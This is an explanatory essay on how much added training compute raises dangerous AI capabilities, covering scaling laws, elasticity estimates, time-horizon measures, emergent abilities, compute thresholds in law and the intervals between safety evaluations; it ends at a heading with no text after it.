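# How Much More Training Compute Raises Dangerous AI Capabilities: Setting a Range from Mixed Evidence

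## What is being measured and why a range is wanted

Large AI models learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit large amounts of text, code and other data. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have increased training compute about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), and their models have become more capable.

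A model's dangerous capabilities are those that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without people. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the compute and changes nothing else, how much better will the model be at one of these tasks?

"Changes nothing else" means that the developer keeps the existing training recipe. The extra compute goes into a larger model, more data, or (normally) both, in the proportion the recipe prescribes.

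### Compute, effective compute and post-training

An NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of them for that week. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they call optimistic, such a run cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. The second run uses ten times as much compute as the first, a difference of one order of magnitude. At fourfold growth a year, training compute increases by that factor in about 20 months.

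Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which covers the bulk of the data. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding it for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training and rarely more than 14%. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, a multiple called the technique's compute-equivalent gain. Leaving post-training out is now harder to justify, and counting every stage is the safer convention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that frontier developers rely heavily on post-training for reasoning and publish too little about its compute for anyone to work out a trend.

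Better algorithms and better data also let a developer get more from the same compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, a run that uses the method has three times the effective compute of an old-style run of the same size. In symbols:

Y = F(A × C)

In the formula Y = F(A × C), C is training compute, A is the multiplier for algorithms and data, and F is whatever function turns effective compute, A × C, into capability, Y. A tenfold increase in A therefore has the same effect on capability as a tenfold increase in C. Because A and C both rise from year to year, the improvement in models over that time doesn't by itself show how much each contributed.

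The formula also assumes that A is the same for small and large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which it changed with scale. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the gain from a better algorithm appears only with more compute, so A × C is an approximation that gets worse over wider ranges of compute.

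### The gain per tenfold compute

The gain per tenfold compute is the change in Y when C increases tenfold and A stays fixed. It equals F(10 × A × C) − F(A × C), in the units of Y.

Where capability is a quantity that can sensibly double or triple, a multiple describes its growth more naturally than a difference does. The convenient number is then the elasticity, which is the exponent e when Y grows in proportion to C^e. Suppose a model can complete two-hour tasks and the elasticity is 0.45. Ten times the compute multiplies the task length by 10^0.45, or about 2.8, which gives 5.6 hours. Doubling the task length would take about 4.7 times the compute. A tenfold increase in compute would give 20 hours if the elasticity were 1, but only about 2.5 hours if it were 0.1.

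The elasticity may differ between tasks and between levels of compute. An elasticity for writing software might be a poor guide to biology, for instance. Heim and Koessler point out that there is little research on how specialised biological models scale, and that data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models.

### The scales on which capability is stated

Researchers state Y on at least five scales.

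- **Benchmark accuracy** is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right.
- **A capability index** merges many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then chooses the values so that an S-shaped curve in the difference between them reproduces the observed scores.
- **Time horizon**, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.
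- **An Elo rating**, familiar from chess, turns wins and losses into points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.
- **Standard deviations among people** place a model within the spread of human ability. One standard deviation above the average is roughly the 84th percentile of whichever group serves as the yardstick, and amateurs and professionals give very different yardsticks.

Suppose a new model has three times the old model's odds of success on every task. On a benchmark where the old model scored 50%, the new one scores 75%. On a very hard benchmark, accuracy rises from 1% to about 3%, and on one the old model had nearly mastered, it rises from 95% to just over 98%. On an Elo scale that treats each task as an opponent, the improvement is about 190 points in all three cases.

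The same problem arises with real models. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. The later figure is about 2.5 times the earlier one, a difference of 426 minutes. If minutes were amounts of capability, this one version update would have added more than the entire previous history of AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses this comparison to argue that AI capability has no good vertical axis. On his reading of METR's data, each doubling of the time horizon goes with roughly six more percentage points on the underlying set of tasks, so the increase from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is about eight points.

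Lewis's argument leaves rankings mostly intact, so a model that scores higher is probably still better. It undermines claims about how much better, including estimates of the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The objection loses some of its force when the scale means something outside the test. For example, it is useful to know how many hours of expert labour an attacker no longer has to pay for, whether or not hours are the "true" unit of ability. But an estimate is almost meaningless without its scale, and converting between scales adds further error.

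### Estimates, ranges and safe bounds

A best estimate is a single number, and a range with a stated probability shows how far off that number might be. For example, Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold for the yearly improvement in algorithms and data, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author therefore sees about a one in five chance that the true value lies outside that interval.

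A safe bound depends on which mistake would do more harm, so no single number is cautious for every purpose. Someone who asks whether a model might become dangerous before its next test should plan on a high gain from compute. But someone who hopes that a cap on training compute would hold dangerous capabilities down should plan on a low gain, because the cap would then have little effect on them.

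The width of the range matters more for larger increases in training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the best estimate of an elasticity is 0.45, with an 80% range of 0.2 to 0.8.

| Increase in compute | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6× | 2.8× | 6.3× |
| 100-fold | 2.5× | 7.9× | 40× |

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of four over a tenfold increase in training compute and by a factor of sixteen over a hundredfold increase, so the best estimate alone would be a bad basis for policy.

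### Compute thresholds in law

Policymakers already rely on some estimate of how much more training compute raises dangerous capabilities, usually without stating it. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower general threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though its provider may try to rebut the presumption. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

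Under the text in *AI Act Documents*, the Commission can amend the European figure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but that it had made no commitment by April 2026. He wrote that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter. They argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and tests of the models themselves to decide which safeguards to require. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with more capability, and more capability with more risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still favor it as a filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can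 check it without seeing the model, and cutting it generally makes the model worse. Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute tracks risk well enough and expects any fixed threshold to go out of date quickly. Both sides accept that the link between compute and risk is loose, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how loose it is, which is an empirical question.

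Under this formula, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more effective compute as A rises. If A has risen tenfold since a legislature chose 10^25 FLOP, a new model trained with that much compute has the effective compute that once took 10^26 FLOP. That is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that the same progress, together with cheaper hardware, lets smaller and poorer developers train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

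This became a live dispute in the United States in late 2026, when David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the cutoff. The second row of the table above shows how much a hundredfold gap changes dangerous capability. With equally good methods, a model at the cutoff would have two-fifths of the leaders' capability at the low end of the range and a fortieth at the high end. If the low end is right, it would be odd to exempt that model. Adding a test of the developer's size is one way to spare small firms without settling how much the gap matters. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train very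 large models and also have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Evaluation intervals

Developers that test for dangerous capabilities also need the number to decide how much further they may train a model after one test before they run the next. Heim and Koessler report that companies can use effective compute to choose these checkpoints, and they cite safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Their paper doesn't give the multiples of effective compute between checkpoints, and the policies are too old to show what the companies do in 2026.

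Suppose a developer tests its model, finds it harmless, and plans to test again once effective compute has risen fourfold. Suppose also that the model would become dangerous at twice its measured level of capability. With an elasticity of 0.45, a fourfold increase in compute multiplies capability by about 1.9, so the next test comes just before the model becomes dangerous. With an elasticity of 0.8, it multiplies capability by about 3, so the model becomes dangerous well before the next test. The developer therefore needs to use the upper end of the range and allow for better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that bring out what a model can already do. For legal thresholds, Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude to cover future improvements in post-training. If those improvements were equivalent to a twentyfold increase in compute, the top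 of the range they cite for past techniques, a tenfold buffer would be too small.

Effective compute also can't be calculated until someone chooses a performance measure to define it. A developer can use the model's prediction error, which falls smoothly as compute grows but is a weak indicator of harm. Or it can use a test of the dangerous capability, which is more relevant but whose results can jump without warning. The developer would then have to run that test to find out whether the interval for running it had passed. Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' internal use for now, but they advise regulators against using it until researchers agree on a standard way to measure it.

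## What theory predicts about compute and task success

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers can predict fairly well how loss changes with training compute, so the simplest theory of capability uses loss to predict success on tasks that people care about.

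### From loss to accuracy

Some loss always remains, because nobody could guess every next word of a text. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of training compute:

L = B × C^(−α)

B and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a B of 1070, an α of 0.155 and an irreducible loss of 1.7. With these values, a run of 10^25 FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.143, and a run of 10^26 FLOP has 0.100. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, although total loss only falls from 1.84 to 1.80.

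Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, go from loss to tasks as follows. Suppose a model must get T tokens right to answer a question. If they ignore the irreducible part, the model gets one token right with probability e^(−L). If each token is also independent of the others, the model gets all of them right with probability

accuracy = exp(−L × T)

Take a benchmark on which L × T is 1 at today's compute, so that accuracy is 37%. With α at 0.155, the formula gives:

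| Training compute, relative to today | L × T | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 1/100 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 89% |

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is steepest at 37% accuracy, where ten times the compute adds about 13 percentage points. Longer answers (a larger T) move the curve to the right without making it steeper, so with this exponent, ten times the compute can add at most about 13 points on any benchmark.

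When L × T is small, the error rate is roughly equal to it, so error falls with the same power of compute as loss. If that power is α, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues put this factor at roughly 90, which implies an α of about 0.15. At that exponent, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, a tenfold cut in error, would take about three million times the compute.

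### From error to time horizon

A small fall in the error rate can still make a large difference to long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of n steps in which the model has the same chance of error, ε, at every step and any error ruins the result. The model finishes with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives the horizon:

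n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%, and an observer might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

Ten times the compute multiplies ε by 0.7, so it multiplies the horizon by about 1.4. If every step takes a skilled person the same time, a two-hour horizon would grow to just under three hours. The elasticity of the time horizon in this chain is α, about 0.15. Comparisons of released models give a higher elasticity, 0.454, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8.

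The factor of 1.4 is itself uncertain. Its exponent comes from the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which fitted one exponent for model size and another for the amount of data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the results and raised the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366. If the developer divides compute between size and data in the best proportion, the new values give an α of about 0.178. Halving the error then takes about 49 times the compute, and tenfold compute multiplies the horizon by 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues also try a 2020 exponent of 0.057, which would give a factor of only 1.14.

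*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives good reasons to prefer the Chinchilla figures. It confirms Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, and cites work that traces Chinchilla's disagreement with the 2020 study to how the older study counted parameters and tuned its training. But confirming that advice doesn't establish how fast loss falls.

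### How well the assumptions hold

METR's data give some reason to doubt that every step carries the same independent risk of error. If it did, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon whatever the error rate, because log(0.5)/log(0.8) is 3.1. Fogelson and colleagues take the ratio in METR's work to be five. Tasks of the same length probably differ a lot in difficulty, so a model's success rate falls more gradually with length than a constant risk would imply.

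Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 1% error rate, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

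Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but errors in the record still led them to make new ones.

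Training models to reason before they answer did stop it, at least in the Qwen3 family. Reasoning also let models complete longer chains of steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. By the formula, a 25-fold increase in horizon should take about a billion times the compute. But this increase came from a change of method, and the formula's gain per tenfold compute assumes that the method stays the same.

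The formula also assumes that any mistake fails the task, although models can sometimes notice and repair an error. If a model repairs a constant share of its errors, its horizon is longer, but tenfold compute still multiplies it by 1.4. The gain is greater if larger models repair a larger share. For example, if tenfold compute raised the repaired share from half to three-quarters, the unrepaired share would halve on top of the 30% fall in errors, and the horizon would grow 2.9-fold.

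The weakest assumption is probably that average loss can stand for the error on a particular step. For example, only a few of the tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model has to learn the rules of addition to predict those few, so a tiny improvement in average loss could hide a large gain in ability.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. In its formula, −log(accuracy) falls as a power of compute, the same shape that the chain predicts. The Apple team corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing and fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage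 points on average. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss gave an average relative error of over 6%, compared with 2% for the direct method.

This is decent support for the shape of the curve, though the test covers less than one order of magnitude and the largest run used less than 1/250 of the European Union's compute threshold. It doesn't support a universal slope, because Krajewski and colleagues had to fit a separate exponent for each benchmark. They warn that exponents may also depend on the training recipe. Their models trained only on general web text stayed near chance on code and mathematics regardless of compute.

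Better methods can change the slope too. Fogelson and colleagues cite work which found that much algorithmic progress raises the exponent, so its benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Theory can therefore predict the kind of curve, but researchers have to measure the slope for each task and training method.

### Gaps that close and gaps that last

Some conclusions depend only on the shape of the curve relating compute to loss. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that spends $1,000 on each new model and a competitor whose spending starts at the same level but grows about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times more compute per dollar, and better algorithms multiply the value of that compute by 2.8. The competitor pulls ahead at first. But reducible loss can't fall below zero, and both developers' models approach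 that limit. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. With the older exponent of 0.057, it peaks after about ten years. They conclude that models trained on small budgets, which they call "meek" models, will eventually come close to the best.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark got closer to the best scores overall. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

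Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, show that the conclusion depends on the measure. If a measure has a ceiling, the gap between two developers must eventually close, because both approach the same limit. Without a ceiling, the gap need not close. If two developers stay a hundredfold apart in compute, their scores on the benchmark in the table are 24 points apart when the smaller one is at today's level, but only 10 points apart once both have 10,000 times more. The larger developer's time horizon, however, is always about twice the smaller one's, at first four hours against two and later 200 hours against 100.

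For measures without a ceiling, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a every year and the other's by a larger factor, b. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are roughly t × log(a) and t × log(b). The ratio between these stays the same however large t becomes. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. So the gap settles at a fixed size on a measure that grows like log log C, closes on one that grows more slowly, and keeps widening on one that grows faster. (The proof also needs the measure to grow in a regular way, without endless speeding up and slowing down.)

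Few useful measures without a ceiling would grow more slowly than log log C, which rises only from 4.05 to 4.09 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Time horizon grows faster, as a power of compute, so gaps in time horizon widen whether the elasticity is 0.15 or 0.454.

The theorem describes the long run, so a gap that will eventually close may first widen for years. The theorem also assumes that small developers continue to benefit from better algorithms and hardware. If leading companies kept their methods secret, small developers would catch up more slowly.

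### Harms with and without a threshold

Some models become dangerous once they can do one particular thing reliably. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Improvement beyond that point adds less to the harm. Success at a fixed task has a ceiling, so developers with small budgets should eventually reach it too, and a cap on training compute can only delay them.

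The length of that delay doesn't depend on the elasticity. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and a law caps training at 10^25. Developers under the cap reach the ability once better algorithms and data cut the compute it requires a hundredfold. That takes about four and a half years at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.8-fold a year, or two years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

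The elasticity affects how much more compute a model needs to reach the danger threshold. If a model must double its time horizon to become dangerous, the theoretical chain implies that it needs about 90 times today's training compute, while an elasticity of 0.45 implies only 4.7 times.

Other harms keep growing with capability. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. If nothing limits them, the developers with the most compute remain the most dangerous, and a cap on compute, while it lasts, can hold a rival back. How far it holds the rival back depends on the elasticity. A hundredfold difference in compute means a twofold difference in capability at an elasticity of 0.15 and an eightfold difference at 0.45. The damage also depends on what defenders can do with their own models, which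 the formulas for a single capability don't include.

Cyberattacks can belong to both groups. A small developer may one day train a model that writes a working exploit, while a large developer's model could still break into more networks before anyone repairs the flaw.

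## Small training runs extrapolated to large ones

Theory leaves the slope open, and the cleanest way to measure it is with a ladder, a series of models trained with the same recipe that differ only in scale. Researchers fit a curve to the results from several small models, extend it to a much larger run, and write down the prediction before training the large model to check it. Because the recipe doesn't change, A in the formula Y = F(A × C) stays fixed, so any change in Y comes from C.

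For loss, the usual curve is

total loss = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. Researchers fit E and the other four constants to the small runs. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. If the developer always splits compute between N and D in the best proportion, the formula reduces to the power law in the last section.

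### The GPT-4 predictions

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained by the same method with 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, using models trained with 1,000 times less compute. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, a relationship that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to other benchmarks. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost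 as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

These are long extrapolations, but OpenAI chose favourable problems. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so it used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It published neither the fitted exponent nor GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders can't calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Even in 2023, some tasks did not follow the pattern. On one, Hindsight Neglect, models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

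### How often task scores follow a simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common the orderly cases are. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for scores that closely followed

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where researchers measure the loss on ordinary text that they kept out of training. The last section's formula, accuracy = exp(−L × T), is a special case of this one, so a task that obeyed the theory would pass the test.

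Only 18 of the 46 tasks passed, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or stayed flat and then jumped. The 39% covers only one study's tasks, so it isn't the chance that the next ladder will work, but those tasks included widely used benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues' accurate predictions show that some tasks are orderly, but a researcher still has to check whether a given task is one of them.

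The same task can also behave differently in different studies. In Gadre and colleagues' results, scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, rose and fell as loss improved. In a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, the scores followed a clean law, even though Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on the same text for both studies. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

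Magnusson and colleagues' results showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because their models covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to be visible.

### Tuning the small models

Even scaling laws that predict loss have had a poor reputation at small scale. A survey found that laws built on models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable, and the two most influential studies, one by Kaplan and colleagues and the other by Hoffmann and colleagues, reached contradictory conclusions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause is poor tuning. Before each run, a developer chooses hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. A bad choice can make the model much worse than it needs to be.

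The researchers trained more than 800 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters at each of four sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters), then fitted their law to the best results. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions during the research, and kept models of 268 million for the final test.

To see how much of this effort was necessary, they repeated the fit with fewer configurations. With four per size, they saw no law, and with 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear, but its predictions for larger models were weak. With 256, its predictions were accurate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the squared error on the test models by 98%.

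The best version of the law predicted the loss of the 268-million-parameter models with a mean squared error of 0.00002, or a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. Bits per character measures loss in a way that doesn't depend on how the developer divides text into tokens. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, so a researcher who tries four has a 72% chance that all of them miss it by more than 0.1. That gap is over 20 times the law's typical error at 268 million parameters.

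At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of configurations come that close, and the chance that all four miss is only 27%. So light tuning hurts small models more than large ones. Because the small models look worse than they should, the fitted curve is too steep and overstates the benefit of compute. Tuning the small models carefully and the large ones only lightly would create the opposite bias.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of hyperparameters that really affect the result, which falls towards one as models grow. If 100 random trials are enough when two hyperparameters matter, their formula gives about 14 for the same precision when one matters and 858 when three do. The smallest models need the most trials, but they also take the least compute to train.

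### How far a ladder can reach

The test model was eight times larger than the largest model in the fit and was trained on proportionally more data, so it used about 64 times more compute. Its training compute was about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European Union's threshold.

Small errors grow as the extrapolation gets longer. Lourie and colleagues derive a formula for this growth in the simple case where the irreducible loss is known and the researcher fits a straight line to the logarithms. Suppose the measured reducible loss of the 34-million-parameter model is 1% too high and the other three measurements are exact. By their formula, the prediction is then 1% too high for a model twice as large, 1.6% too high for one eight times as large, and 2.7% too high at 10,000 times the compute, the distance over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

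Errors of that size would be tolerable. A greater problem is that nobody knows the irreducible loss, and small models' losses are too far above it to estimate it precisely. The researchers fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

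The constants from the last section show what this can do to the gain per tenfold compute. Suppose the total losses they give for runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, 1.843 and 1.800, are right but the irreducible loss is uncertain by 0.05 either way:

| Irreducible loss | Fall in reducible loss with tenfold compute | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 22% | 1.3× |
| 1.70 | 30% | 1.4× |
| 1.75 | 46% | 1.9× |

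Raising the irreducible loss from 1.65 to 1.75, a change of about 6%, moves the elasticity from 0.11 to 0.27.

The same uncertainty can reverse a comparison between designs. A transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, can come before or after each main block. Lourie and colleagues used their method to compare the two placements. Putting the layers before each block worked better at every size where the law was reliable. When extrapolated far beyond those sizes, the result depended on whether both designs were assumed to approach the same irreducible loss. If they were, "before" stayed ahead, but if the two values were allowed to differ, "after" eventually did better.

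OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 shows that a much longer extrapolation can be accurate. But it is a single case, and companies have less reason to publish predictions that fail.

### Sudden improvement

A series of small training runs is least useful for predicting an ability when every model in the series lacks it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argues that such abilities can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities behave this way, several tenfold increases in compute might add nothing before the next one adds a great deal.

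Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule produces much of the suddenness. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, each digit is a separate token, and errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
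| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, while the share of answers that are entirely correct stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would probably score exactly zero on a test with 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the way answers are scored can make steady improvement look sudden. It examined OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. Ability appeared to jump when only completely correct answers counted, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection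 of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

This probably explains many of the early examples, but it doesn't rule out emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects that a smooth score can improve when the model's ability hasn't. The Brier score, one of the measures Schaeffer and colleagues used, penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always certain of the first option gets an average penalty of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets half that, 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Using continuous measures that they consider suitable, Du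 and colleagues still find sudden improvement once loss falls below a certain level.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). A model might raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30%, yet get the question wrong because its probability for one wrong answer rose from 15% to 35%.

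Many harms occur only if every step succeeds, so an attacker gains little from an exploit with four of its five steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore more useful for forecasting than as reassurance. If the error on each step falls smoothly, evaluators should measure that error before models start to complete the whole task.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict sudden improvements. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task made improvement begin in weaker models, and that more examples moved the starting point further. They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the starting points, and extended it back to the few examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

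The predictions were checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, as in the last section). The predictions worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute for exam questions and 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows fourfold a year, these predictions would give about six months to a year of warning.

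The method also gives only the point where improvement begins. Snell and colleagues modelled the rise after that point as a straight line for convenience and didn't try to predict its slope, which determines the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

### Why the training data have to match

Most of this work uses loss as a proxy for ability, which is reasonable only when comparing models trained on the same data. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss but be good at different things, depending largely on their training data.

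Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, changing one part of the model or its training at a time. Models of different sizes fell on almost the same curve, as did transformers and Mamba, a very different design. Changing how text was split into tokens also made little difference. Changing the training data, however, moved the models onto a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted the curve slightly.

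They measured loss on the right answer rather than accuracy. On a set of hard science questions, their Mamba models never did better than chance, although this loss followed the curve closely. Other evidence suggests that the finding also applies to accuracy. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. At the same loss on a shared sample of web text, the second version had begun to improve on exam questions and CommonsenseQA, while the first had not. When Lourie and colleagues kept the data fixed, models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several tasks, whatever their size or architecture.

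A slope measured on a ladder of small training runs therefore applies only to the dataset used for those runs. Researchers who train on public web text can't assume that their result holds for a company that trains on far more code, since at equal loss the company's models could be much better at finding software flaws. Scaling up can also change the data, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Ten times the compute calls for about three times as many tokens, and a developer that has already used its best sources must get the rest elsewhere.

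### Ladders and dangerous tasks

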